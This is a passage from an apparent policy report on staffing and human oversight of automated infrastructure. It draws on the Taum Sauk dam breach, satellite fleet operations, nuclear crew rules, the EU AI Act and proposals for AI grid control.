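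In 2004 AmerenUE lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane. To avoid piercing it, engineers tied the pipes that held the new sensors to cables instead of bolting them to the wall. Some of the fastenings later failed, and the pipes bent sideways, raising the sensors. A pressure sensor measures the depth of water above it, so the readings became too low.

Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when the water touched them. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) describes how staff and contractors disabled this protection step by step, mostly to avoid false shutdowns. They raised the lower probe to five inches above the lowest point of the wall and the upper probe to eight, and added a 60-second delay. They also changed the program so that both probes had to be wet, which meant the lower one could no longer stop the pumps alone. The upper probe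 could respond only after the reservoir had overflowed. No formal procedure required anyone to test such changes.

AmerenUE had a clear warning on 25 September 2005, when a worker visiting the site saw wind blowing waves over the wall. He phoned the remote operator, who started the generators to lower the water, perhaps half an hour after the sighting. In early October, staff found the bent pipes. They lowered the water level at which the pumps shut off by two feet, began checking the true level by eye once a week, and planned the repair for the spring. The Southeast Missourian reported that the plant's superintendent later told police investigators he felt pressure from his bosses after ordering the lower level.

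The new cut-off was three feet below the lowest point of the wall, but by 14 December the sensors were reading about four feet too low. The times come from FERC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:13 | The second of two pumps starts |
| 23:20 | The indicated level drops by 1.5 feet although both pumps are running |
| 04:43 | One pump stops |
| 05:15 | The last pump stops. The indicated level is about three feet below the lowest point of the wall, the water is more than half a foot above it, and the wall gives way |
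| 05:35 | The indicated level has fallen by more than 80 feet |
| 05:38 | The remote operator logs abnormal readings |
| 05:40 | The operator notifies the plant superintendent |
| 05:41 | The county's emergency dispatcher receives a call about water on the highway |
| 06:00 | The superintendent confirms that the water below the plant is muddy, and the fire department and sheriff contact him about the breach |

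The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured five people.

A guard at the reservoir might not have prevented this, although a person there did in September. The water had been overflowing for only six or seven minutes when the last pump stopped, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials. In the dark and rain, a guard would have had to be at the right part of a two-kilometre wall and get the pump stopped almost at once.

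The crew had a much better chance nearly six hours earlier. In the 20 minutes after 23:20, the indicated level rose by little more than a foot, although two pumps normally raised it by about three in that time. The control system recorded the rate of change but had no alarm for an implausible one. Such an alarm would have let the operator safely stop the pumps and send someone to look. A camera pointed at a painted scale on the wall would also have given her a reading that did not depend on the sensors. Manual override failed only because she lacked a reliable level reading, since she had the authority to stop the pumps, a working link and equipment that responded to commands.

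The best chance to prevent the breach came even earlier, when the company learned that the sensors were unreliable. It knew for over two months and did not repair them, so the staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable", Water Power Magazine reported. That is hard to dispute, because AmerenUE had a diver's advice in October and the materials in November. Planners should therefore set a deadline for repairing any instrument that a remote crew depends on. If the company misses the deadline, the plant should stop or have someone on site to watch it.

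### How much the record can support

Valemon has been under remote control for almost nine years. Even if that control never seriously failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as one every three years, at 95% confidence. Showing that such failures happen less than once a century would take about 300 years of operation without one, added up over similar platforms. Few such platforms exist, and Havtil knew of only one field in Norwegian waters, Oseberg H, that already operates the way Munin will.

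Failures that cause no harm rarely become public, which makes the record look better than it is. Companies announce when they open a control room but have little reason to report a night when both operators missed an alarm. Havtil does publish its audits, although it withheld parts of the one on Yggdrasil's control room.

These sites also ran on fixed logic. Learned controllers have a much shorter record in process plants. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's owner adopted it for regular use the next year. But a controller that fails every 12 days on average could still run for 35 days without a failure, and one that fails every four months could run for a full year. The controller also ran only one column, in a plant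 with its own operators, so the trial is weak evidence for leaving a whole site to a learned model and a remote crew.

Before relying on any such record, a planner should ask the owner for the site's log of automatic shutdowns, lost links, unplanned visits, bypassed functions and attempted takeovers. Forty harmless shutdowns would be good evidence that the valves close when they should, but almost no evidence that the operators could keep a plant running through a fault, which a grid crew has to do.

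## Checking the plan against satellite fleets

Satellites provide a much larger operating record than unmanned platforms, because a fleet of several thousand adds several thousand satellite-years every year. Some satellite crews also go further than platform crews and leave the control centre empty at night.

### Why nobody watches each satellite

A satellite in low orbit is within reach of a given ground station for only minutes at a time, so operators can't watch it continuously. *Automated fleet commissioning workflows at Planet* (Gutierrez Ahumada, Doerksen and Zeller, 2021) reports that each antenna at Planet, a company that photographs the Earth's land every day, can communicate with only one satellite at a time. Satellites just released from the same rocket fly close together, so they need the same antennas at the same time.

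Between contacts with the ground, a satellite has to operate without human help. In safe mode, it stops its normal work, keeps its batteries charged and waits for instructions. Planet's small Dove satellites start out in a passive version of safe mode, with no steering and no scheduled tasks, and most could stay in it indefinitely. However, safe mode does not prevent collisions, because the satellite is still in orbit among the others.

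Satellite fleets have also grown too large for operators to check each satellite individually. McGill (2022), in *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites*, describes how Planet used to have two operators on duty day and night to check the data from every contact with its larger satellites, the SkySats. Filling those two positions takes a staff of just over ten, and Planet had only 21 SkySats. Automation ended the night shifts and cut the daily monitoring of about 200 smaller satellites, the Doves, from four hours to 30 minutes, or nine seconds per satellite. Engineers now look at figures for the whole fleet and open one satellite's data only when it stands out.

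Gutierrez Ahumada and colleagues report a team of "just a handful of engineers" for more than a hundred satellites. By 2022, engineers took turns being on call for the Doves, one per week, and the daily check took about an hour. The SkySats had fewer automated responses and took three full days of an engineer's week. These are among the highest published figures for units per person, but they don't count people at a desk, and the same engineers also write the automation.

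### A night without operators

Heinrich Hertz, a German communications satellite launched in July 2023, is in a geostationary orbit, where ground stations can reach it at any hour. Its operators could therefore have kept a night shift, but they chose to save the money. The control centre has staff from 8 am to 5 pm on weekdays. Böcker, Biggins and Schmeing (2025), in *Lights-Out*, and Beer, Biggins and Moorhouse (2025), in *Heinrich Hertz Lights Out Geostationary Operations*, describe what happens the rest of the time:

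1. Software sends commands from a prepared schedule and checks readings from the satellite and the ground stations against limits.
2. If something goes wrong on board, the satellite first tries to fix it alone.
3. If that fails, software on the ground can start a prepared procedure within 60 seconds.
4. If the procedure fails, or the fault needs a person, the system texts at least two people. It has four text-message gateways on different mobile networks, two in each of two control centres.
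5. An on-call engineer logs in from home to diagnose the fault. She can request certain prepared tasks but can't send commands directly, so for anything else she has to travel to the control centre.

The satellite also carries a military payload, so the text message gives only the problem's severity, and the remote screens leave out classified readings. For some faults, diagnosis can't really begin until the engineer arrives.

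The satellite can run by itself for 48 hours, but a weekend lasts 63 hours, from Friday at 5 pm to Monday at 8 am. If a fault began at 5 pm on Friday and nobody received a message, the 48 hours would run out at 5 pm on Sunday, 15 hours before anyone came in. The four gateways protect against a failed mobile network, but not against monitoring software that stops and sends nothing, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. A test message at a fixed time each evening would reveal such a failure, provided the engineers phone in when it doesn't arrive.

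Planet has to fit a similar cycle into a short contact. During each contact, its software checks the readings and the event log. If it finds one known anomaly and more than two minutes remain, it tries the prepared response, checks the result and alerts the engineers. If the response fails, or if several anomalies appear together, the software puts the satellite into safe mode. This rule is sensible because several anomalies at once suggest a fault that the prepared responses don't fit. A guide from The Aerospace Corporation (2013), an American research organisation, sets out the same order for human crews, who take fixed steps until the satellite is safe before a team investigates.

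Running satellites unattended takes a lot of preparation. Beer and colleagues consider it crucial to analyse the possible failures and choose a response to each, much like the task list for a crew. Even so, when the Heinrich Hertz satellite began running unattended, the system handled some anomalies in unexpected ways, and staff corrected it on the next working day. The European Space Agency withdrew people from the control room of its Cluster satellites in stages, starting with short absences in 2015 and lengthening them in 2016 (ESA, 2016). Withdrawing in stages is a good way to find such surprises while someone is still nearby.

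### How a satellite avoids a collision

Collision avoidance shows how far operators have handed decisions to software. It starts with tracking. Radar and other sensors estimate where each object is going, and a screening service compares the predicted paths. If two objects will pass close to each other, the service sends a warning with the expected miss distance and the uncertainty in both paths. From these, software calculates the probability of a collision. When the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is roughly:

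probability = R² / (2σ²) × exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the expected miss distance, and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. If R is 5 metres and d is 500 metres, raising σ from 100 to 200 metres increases the probability from about 5 in a billion to about 1 in 73,000, which is nearly 3,000 times higher. An operator who publishes a path with too small an uncertainty can therefore cause other operators' software to miss a real danger.

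The satellite manoeuvres if the probability of a collision is above a threshold. SpaceX's July 2026 filing with the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, gives the usual industry threshold as 1 in 10,000 and the company's own as 3 in 10 million (SpaceX, 2026). If a fleet ignored 10,000 warnings a year that were all just below the usual threshold, it could expect about one collision a year. If they were all just below SpaceX's threshold, it could expect one about every 330 years. Under the formula for when an AI should call a person, SpaceX's threshold makes sense if a collision is about three million times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. An automatic manoeuvre uses fuel but doesn't interrupt anybody, so software can use a threshold that would overwhelm a crew with alarms.

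From December 2025 to May 2026, SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, about one every 76 seconds. The averages in the filing imply a fleet of roughly 9,800 satellites, each manoeuvring about once every eight to ten days. The fleet made 148,696 manoeuvres in the previous six months, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026).

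In 22 cases, a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object, usually one that was drifting | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predicted paths | 5 |
| Outage of Space-Track, the American service that delivers the warnings | 3 |
| Another operator's satellite was manoeuvring, and its published path was inaccurate or missing | 2 |

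That is about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX compiled the figures itself and doesn't give the probability of a collision in the 22 cases. In every case, the cause was that the software didn't have good data in time.

Having a person approve each manoeuvre would probably have prevented few of the 22 failures, because the reviewers would have seen the same data as the software. They would also approve more than a thousand sound manoeuvres a day, which would encourage them to approve without looking. At 47 manoeuvres an hour and four minutes each, the checks would keep about three people fully busy. Keeping utilisation below 70% would take five people on duty and a total staff of about 26, which SpaceX could surely afford.

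Approval also takes time. *Stargaze*, SpaceX's article about its tracking system, describes how another operator's satellite changed course in late 2025, five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, cutting the expected miss distance from about 9,000 metres to 60. The system detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a manoeuvre. SpaceX suggests that a need for human approval might have prevented this response. That seems doubtful if someone is on duty, since four hours were left. SpaceX has a stronger case against slow screening, which usually takes several hours and could have used up most of the time before anyone knew a decision was needed.

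### Aeolus and the missing page

SpaceX staff still coordinate with other satellite operators. They did so hundreds of times in the six months the filing covers, which is at most a few times a day. According to SpaceX's *Satellite Operators*, someone answers the phone at all hours, and urgent emails page the collision-avoidance staff.

On 28 August 2019, SpaceX and ESA emailed each other about an upcoming close approach between a Starlink satellite and Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured wind. The probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and both teams decided that neither satellite needed to move. Updates from the US Air Force then raised the probability to about 1 in 590, according to SpaceX's statement in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*. A bug in SpaceX's on-call paging system kept its operator from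 seeing the later messages.

ESA wrote again and got no answer. It already knew that the Starlink satellite would stay on course, so it moved Aeolus half an orbit before the two were due to meet. "Only one needs to take action," an ESA official said in Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*. The missing pager alert did no harm because ESA knew SpaceX's plan. If ESA had thought that SpaceX might also move its satellite, it would have had to guess in which direction.

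The 28 August decision was reasonable given the data available that day, but new data invalidated it within days. A decision not to act should therefore have a scheduled recheck, and that recheck shouldn't depend on a single pager.

ESA warned afterwards that manual collision avoidance "will become impossible" as satellites multiply, GeekWire reported. That is now true of negotiating manoeuvres by email. If each Starlink manoeuvre in the latest filing had taken one operator an hour of analysis and messages, 47 people would have been busy around the clock.

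### When the ground system fails

Looking after satellites one by one doesn't help when the system that serves all of them breaks. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, lost its navigation and timing services for six days in July 2019, according to the European GNSS Service Centre. The fault was in ground equipment that generates the system's time and predicts the satellites' orbits, and it affected both control centres, at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2019) explained that recovery took days because the system was so complex and the team had to work out how the faults depended on one another.

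An independent inquiry blamed the July Galileo outage on defective installation and mishandling of temporary equipment during an upgrade, according to de Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*. The outage may not have broken the published service standard, which allowed 6.9 days without service in any 30, according to berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage*. A planner whose crew depends on a shared service should check how long an outage the service contract permits.

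Starlink's outage on 24 July 2025 was shorter but far more widespread than any satellite failure could be. Software that runs the core network failed, and a service with more than six million users went down for about two and a half hours, according to TechCentral's *Starlink suffers rare global outage*. ISPreview's *Starlink Says Global Broadband Outage Caused by Internal Software Failure* (2025) reports that SpaceX later blamed a software upgrade procedure. Network measurements in ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) showed that connections came back unevenly, with no clear regional pattern.

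Both outages began with work on the ground system, and a second control centre only partly protects against that. Heinrich Hertz has two centres far enough apart that one fire, flood or power cut should not disable both, but Galileo's centres were in different countries and still failed together. Planet tests new satellite software on the ground, then on a few satellites, before installing it on the fleet. The company should upgrade its control centres in stages too, running the fleet from one upgraded centre for a while and leaving the other unchanged so that the crew can switch back.

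### What a grid can borrow

Planet's staffing ratio is of little use to a grid company. If one of 200 Dove satellites stops working, Planet loses about 0.5% of its images. SpaceX removes working satellites from orbit when long-term forecasts suggest that they might fail. A grid company can't discard a substation like that, because customers would lose their supply and the power would move to neighbouring lines. It also can't wait 48 hours over a weekend for staff to return. A platform that can shut in its wells is more like a satellite, so on-call staff may be enough if they can reach it.

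The closest parallel is between two satellite operators that both use automatic control and two neighbouring grids that each have an AI controller. Suppose the line between the grids carries 100 megawatts too much. If each controller cuts the flow by 100, it drops by 200, and each may then try to correct the result. If each waits for the other to act, the line trips.

SpaceX has an arrangement with operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits that sets who must avoid a collision. The passing satellite is responsible while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. If the other operator does nothing, or only part of what is needed, SpaceX can still act, and neither has to phone the other each time. Similarly, if a power line will trip in ten minutes, one controller could have the first four minutes to act, and the other could take over if the overload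 remained. Crews can check such a rule beforehand, which they can't do with the responses two learned models produce on the spot.

The rule works only if each side knows what the other is doing. In October 2026, SpaceX named unshared trajectory data as the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). The company wants regulators to make its competitors report more. Its own list of failures only partly supports the claim, since 12 of the 22 came from poor radar tracking, mostly of drifting objects. The principle is still sound. SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour, but a grid controller would have to share its planned switching and output changes within seconds.

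Neighbouring grid operators are often better prepared to coordinate than satellite operators because they already have joint procedures, which the French and Spanish operators used when power swung across their grids in 2025. Satellite operators don't always know whom to call. SpaceX complains that many Chinese and Russian operators share neither trajectories nor contact details. But a grid controller's actions have wider effects. A satellite that moves aside changes only its own path, whereas the measures that calmed the swings in Spain also raised the voltage. Each controller therefore has to check how a planned action would affect the whole shared network, not just the overloaded line. The two crews should also rehearse what to do when one side doesn't answer the telephone, since SpaceX's pager went unanswered in 2019.

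## Meeting the legal rules on staffing and human oversight

A planner who has a task list, a staffing calculation and a record of drills still has to show a regulator that the crew meets the legal requirements. Regulators set these requirements in three ways. Some fix a minimum crew, some let a company justify its own crew with analysis and simulator trials, and others impose a general duty of effective oversight and leave the company to work out what that takes. American nuclear regulation is the most useful case to study in detail because it has applied the first two approaches to the same kind of equipment.

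### Fixed crews for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, traditionally sets minimum crew sizes using a table in section 50.54(m) of its rules. One running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators, who may direct others. Two reactors run from one control room need at least three operators and two senior operators. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and a licensed person must be at the controls of every fuelled reactor.

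An inspector can enforce this by counting people and checking their licences, which require an NRC examination. The table sets a ratio but no response time. It is also based on a certain kind of plant and has no entry for more than two reactors in one control room. In its guidance on exemptions, the NRC concedes that crew rules based on existing reactors may no longer fit new designs. To get an exemption, a company must submit a staffing plan and analyses that justify it.

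### NuScale's twelve reactors

NuScale designed a plant in which one control room would run up to 12 small reactors. Repeating the two-reactor crew six times would put 30 licensed people on each shift. NuScale first proposed six and later three, and in 2021 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted three. At 5.1 people per position, a three-person crew requires a total staff of about 15, compared with 153 for a 30-person crew.

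The argument rested on the design as well as the crew. Natural circulation cools the reactors, and none of the accidents the design must withstand requires an operator to act. NuScale then analysed the remaining tasks and put crews through demanding events on a simulator.

This is much better evidence than a ratio borrowed from another plant, but it has limits. NuScale had no operating plant, so the simulator modeled a design with no operating record. Simulator trials are also few, and if a crew handled 20 independent simulated emergencies without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The case for three people therefore depends heavily on the claim that the reactors would stay safe if the crew did nothing.

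### Part 53 and the generally licensed operator

The NRC built that claim into a general rule, Part 53, which it finalised in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026). The rule, in force since April, divides plants by whether they need operators to limit the consequences of an accident.

Where they do, the company has to show, with supporting human factors analysis, that the number, positions and qualifications of its operators are sufficient. The NRC licenses each operator individually. Where they don't, the plant can use generally licensed operators. The regulation itself licenses them once they hold the job and meet its conditions, so they don't apply to the NRC individually. The company trains and examines them under programmes the NRC has approved.

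eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the staffing plan for these plants to provide enough people to "continually monitor" the fuelled reactors and to keep someone responsible at all times. People with engineering expertise must also be available to help the shift with situations outside its procedures and training. Operators at both kinds of plant must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work.

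None of these rules sets a staffing ratio. The word "immediately" applies to the control, but a person still has to notice that something is wrong before using it. Continual monitoring is a doubtful standard because attention fades quickly. A company can formally comply by assigning someone to watch, but it needs tested alarms for the monitoring to be effective.

Reviewers have little guidance for judging staffing plans. The NRC's draft guidance on the subject, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, covers only plants with individually licensed operators, so it leaves out the plants likely to propose the smallest crews.

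### Proposed Part 57

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed a further rule, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of similarly low risk. According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the rule would permit remote and autonomous operation and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet. The rule's text, in the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), makes this depend on several conditions.

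A reactor qualifies based on the potential consequences of an accident rather than its power. An accident must not expose a person outside the site who takes no protective action to more than 1 rem, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The reactor may hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with 71 to 154 tonnes in large American reactors at the start of a fuel cycle. Its required design features include cooling that works without active equipment and a reaction that tends to slow as power rises.

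A plant that stays within the dose limit without any operator action counts as "operator-independent" and can use generally licensed operators. Any other plant is "operator-dependent" and needs individually licensed operators, who must have medical examinations and NRC-approved training.

Both kinds need a staffing plan backed by human factors analysis. The NRC must approve the plan, which becomes part of the operating licence, so the company can't cut the crew without a licence amendment. Operators must receive plant data and be able to send staff out promptly and start a shutdown immediately from their location. The staffing clause omits Part 53's requirement for continual monitoring, but it requires the human factors analysis even for operator-independent plants, which Part 53 does not.

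No clause sets a maximum number of reactors per operator. The general licence covers the "facility or facilities" where the operator works, which allows for several. A reviewer should therefore check that separately approved plans for different plants don't rely on the same person at the same time.

Part 57 would also let a reactor change its output automatically on instructions from outside, which the traditional rules forbid. On a grid run by AI, those instructions could come from the grid's software. An automatic protection system with extra margin, an automated controller, or an operator must be able to block any instruction that would endanger the plant. The protection system is the best choice of the three because its limits are fixed, and an operator overseeing 20 reactors may not see the instruction in time.

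### What "operator-independent" leaves out

The dose limit measures radiation outside the site, not the harm from losing electricity or heat, although the NRC expects some of these reactors to serve remote communities and military bases. The plan could therefore satisfy the nuclear rule and still restore service too slowly. Suppose a faulty software update shuts down 20 reactors that share one operator, and she must spend an hour checking each one before it can restart. All 20 are safe, but the last community waits 19 hours before she begins checking its reactor.

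The treatment of emergencies is also awkward, because the NRC does not expect generally licensed operators to influence radiation safety, yet would let them approve a departure from the licence conditions when the public needs immediate protection. Its reason is that it cannot foresee every situation. These operators would need less preparation than others, with no medical examination and no required NRC approval of their training programme, though the NRC would approve the examinations. A full-scale simulator would be optional for both kinds of operator. The NRC recognises that at some plants very long periods may pass before anyone has to work the controls by hand. The company would have to run a programme to keep operators proficient, but could design it itself.

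Bainbridge's objection that automation leaves the hardest problems to people who are out of practice applies here almost unchanged. The NRC's best answer is the limit on fuel, which it describes as an extra defence against very unlikely events with releases larger than those analysed. With so little material in the reactor, even a bad decision can do only limited harm. This is reasonable for a ten-tonne reactor, but a grid or a large dam has no equivalent limit.

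Displays matter more as operators move farther from the plant. Specialists in ANS's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* point out that operators with few physical cues will depend entirely on how clearly the screens show the plant's condition. Part 57 requires basic safety displays at every plant, including a direct indication of whether important valves are open. It requires state-of-the-art human factors design only where the plant needs an operator's action to stay within the dose limit, or where a credible mistake could cause the plant to exceed that limit. Part 53 requires such design wherever people support safety or emergency functions.

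### Objections, and the state of the rule

The NRC has not decided whether to allow remote and autonomous operation, which it calls a "paradigm shift." It asked the public whether it should and, if so, with what additional requirements.

The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected to the rule in June, in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). They argue that many of the reactor designs are largely untested, and that the NRC would decide each application case by case, with few objective benchmarks for outsiders to check. This opening argument concerns the whole rule, but it applies well to staffing, because "sufficient" staffing means whatever the company's analysis supports and the NRC accepts. The accident analysis behind it is also flexible. The company may assume a worst case regardless of probability, or do more work to justify a milder and more credible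 one. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could therefore have different site boundaries.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews the NRC's safety work, raised concerns in a May letter. A participant at a public meeting said the committee had found the rule too broad, according to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026). This second-hand remark doesn't show what the committee thought about crews.

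Supporters reply that old rules impose costs with no matching benefit. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, presents the proposal in *Part 57* as a test of whether regulators can match the burden to the risk. The NRC estimates savings of $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, depending on how it discounts future costs. But according to its *Proposed Part 57*, it also plans to rely on targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors, so plants with fewer staff on site would also have fewer people checking them.

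An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final Part 57 rule. The rule was not yet final on 28 October, when a different measure became the first major change to reactor rules completed under that order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). A company planning a remote crew should treat the conditions above as proposals unless it can cite a final text in the Federal Register. The older framework may also change, since the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in the summer (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

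### The European duty of effective oversight

The European Union's AI Act takes the third approach. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

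- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article obliges the company using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

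These duties closely match the questions of whether an operator learns of a problem, understands it and has the means to act. But for infrastructure, the Act sets no staffing ratio, no response time and no takeover drill that a crew must pass. The only headcount in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match. An electricity company could therefore declare one person with a stop button sufficient for 500 substations, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise. However, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the regulator would have grounds to ask for the time test and the drill results.

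On a grid, which has no safe state of its own, a lawful stop also needs a fallback controller.

The Act's scope is also unclear. Its definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover an AI that switches power lines. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A company could argue that its main grid controller is necessary and therefore not covered. That reading would exempt the most consequential software while regulating the alarms around it, which is very unlikely to be the Act's purpose. Until a court or regulator settles the question, it is safer to assume that the controller is high-risk.

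The Act, adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company relying on the later date should confirm that the amendment appears in the EU's Official Journal. Most systems already in service when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so owners have a reason to install systems early and then change them little.

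### Certified grid operators and the authority to cut supply

North American grid rules regulate operators' qualifications and the results they must achieve, but let each company decide the size of its crew. NERC requires the organisations that balance, operate and coordinate the grid to staff their real-time desks with people who hold its certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so a certified person must hold the post even if software does most of the work.

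The rules also set deadlines. If the grid exceeds a limit whose breach could start a cascading failure, operators must bring it back within bounds in 30 minutes, or sooner if that limit requires it. After the sudden loss of a large generator, operators generally have 15 minutes to restore the balance in their area. Planners can use these deadlines to work out how large a crew they need. In the earlier surge example, two operators needed 76 minutes to reach the last of 40 calls. If that call concerned one of these critical limits, the company would break the 30-minute rule, however well qualified the operators were.

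When nothing else will work in time, operators have to disconnect customers. NERC's emergency rules require plans for operators to do this by hand, fast enough for the emergency. The operator on duty needs the authority to do it without waiting for a manager. The investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the cascade. They recommended protecting operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. That protection alone would not have been enough in 2003, because FirstEnergy's operators didn't know about the trouble.

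### Fixed minimums or flexible rules

The rules differ most in what an outsider can check:

| Rule | Staffing ratio | Response time | Test of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional American reactor rule | Yes, by number of reactors and control rooms | None for the crew | NRC examination of each operator |
| NuScale's approved plan | Three people for up to 12 reactors | None as a general figure | Simulator trials of crews, and individual examinations |
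| Part 53 | None | Shutdown control must work immediately | Examinations, under approved programmes |
| Proposed Part 57 | None | Shutdown control must work immediately | Examinations, under approved programmes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None for infrastructure | None | None specified |
| NERC's grid rules | None | Up to 30 minutes for critical limits | Certification examination |

An examination shows that a person knows the job, but not that the crew can handle several failures at once, which NuScale's trials were meant to test.

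A fixed minimum protects the crew from optimistic analyses and cost cutting, but it is a crude safeguard. Thirty operators for NuScale's 12 reactors would probably have had very little to do, while the same number could be too few for a plant with bad alarms. Companies also tend to plan for the minimum, whether or not it is enough.

Flexible rules can fit the crew to the equipment, but the company that wants a smaller crew also writes the analysis supporting it. The regulator needs enough skilled staff to challenge that analysis and clear criteria for rejecting it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, wants regulators to keep the current human factors requirements as a minimum, and it also supports Part 53's risk-based approach.

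Combining a staffing analysis with a fixed minimum crew seems right, with the balance depending on whether the equipment can shut down safely. If it reliably shuts itself down and losing its output does little harm, a regulator can accept a crew size justified by analysis alone. If a shutdown would itself be the accident, as on a national grid, the regulator should also set a minimum that no analysis can lower. That minimum could be two qualified people awake at the desk at all times, since one person can't cover her own breaks and may miss her own mistakes.

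Part 57's licensing mechanism offers a way to enforce flexible staffing rules. Once the NRC approves a plant's staffing plan, the plant must have the number of staff the plan specifies, and an inspector can still check this by counting them. A regulator could also include in the approval the time budgets and drill results on which that number depends, and require a new approval when the company adds units, changes the AI or fails a drill. The regulator should also publish the staffing number. San Francisco's officials could not get the equivalent figure from Waymo.

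## Judging what proposals for AI grid control assume about operators

Few of these legal rules set a response time or a workload, so a reviewer has to get both from the proposal itself. Almost all proposals for AI in grid control promise that a person will stay in charge, and some describe precisely how the software requests approval. But they rarely state how many requests an operator would get in an hour or how long she would need to check each one.

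### From forecasts to agents

Grid companies first wanted AI mainly to inform operators. In 2024 CIGRÉ listed data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems AI could help with. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations came out the same year, before agents that run grid software were in daily use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster at critical moments.

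Meanwhile, researchers trained software to operate a grid in simulation. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants' software had to keep a simulated grid running through line failures and changes in demand, and a blackout ended the run. A 2021 round also scored whether the software warned an operator before it failed, and limited the number of warnings. Scoring warnings was sensible, but the operator was imaginary, so the round didn't test whether a person could use them.

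Most of the newer proposals use a language model to run existing grid software. The model picks a calculation, fills in the inputs and explains the result.

### Assistants that run grid studies

eGridGPT comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which also developed the SEA-IT alarm tool. When an operator asks it a question, a language model runs simulations on a digital twin, a computer model of the grid fed with real measurements, and turns the results into a recommendation. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, call human oversight crucial.

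*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide presentation by Kroposki, a director at the laboratory, gives an example of what this oversight could look like. During a disturbance, SEA-IT displays three yes-or-no questions to the operator: whether to restart a data link, re-run a power-flow calculation, and redispatch the generators under automatic control. A needless recalculation does no harm, but a wrong redispatch changes the output of power stations while the frequency is already falling. Yet all three questions have the same format, and the example gives no time limit and no default if the operator doesn't answer. Kroposki also mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. If only 2% of those led to a question, the operator would get 20 questions an hour.

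Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system that divides the work among several agents. One schedules generation, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and look for equipment that could fail. According to the paper, language models coordinate the agents, but all numbers come from established grid software, and the system verifies them before showing them to the user.

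*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) points out that a language model gives wrong numbers with the same confidence and in the same format as right ones, so an operator can't judge its answer without running the trusted tool again. GridMind's design answers this objection because the trusted tool has already run, but the operator still has to judge whether it ran the right study, for the right hour and the right part of the network.

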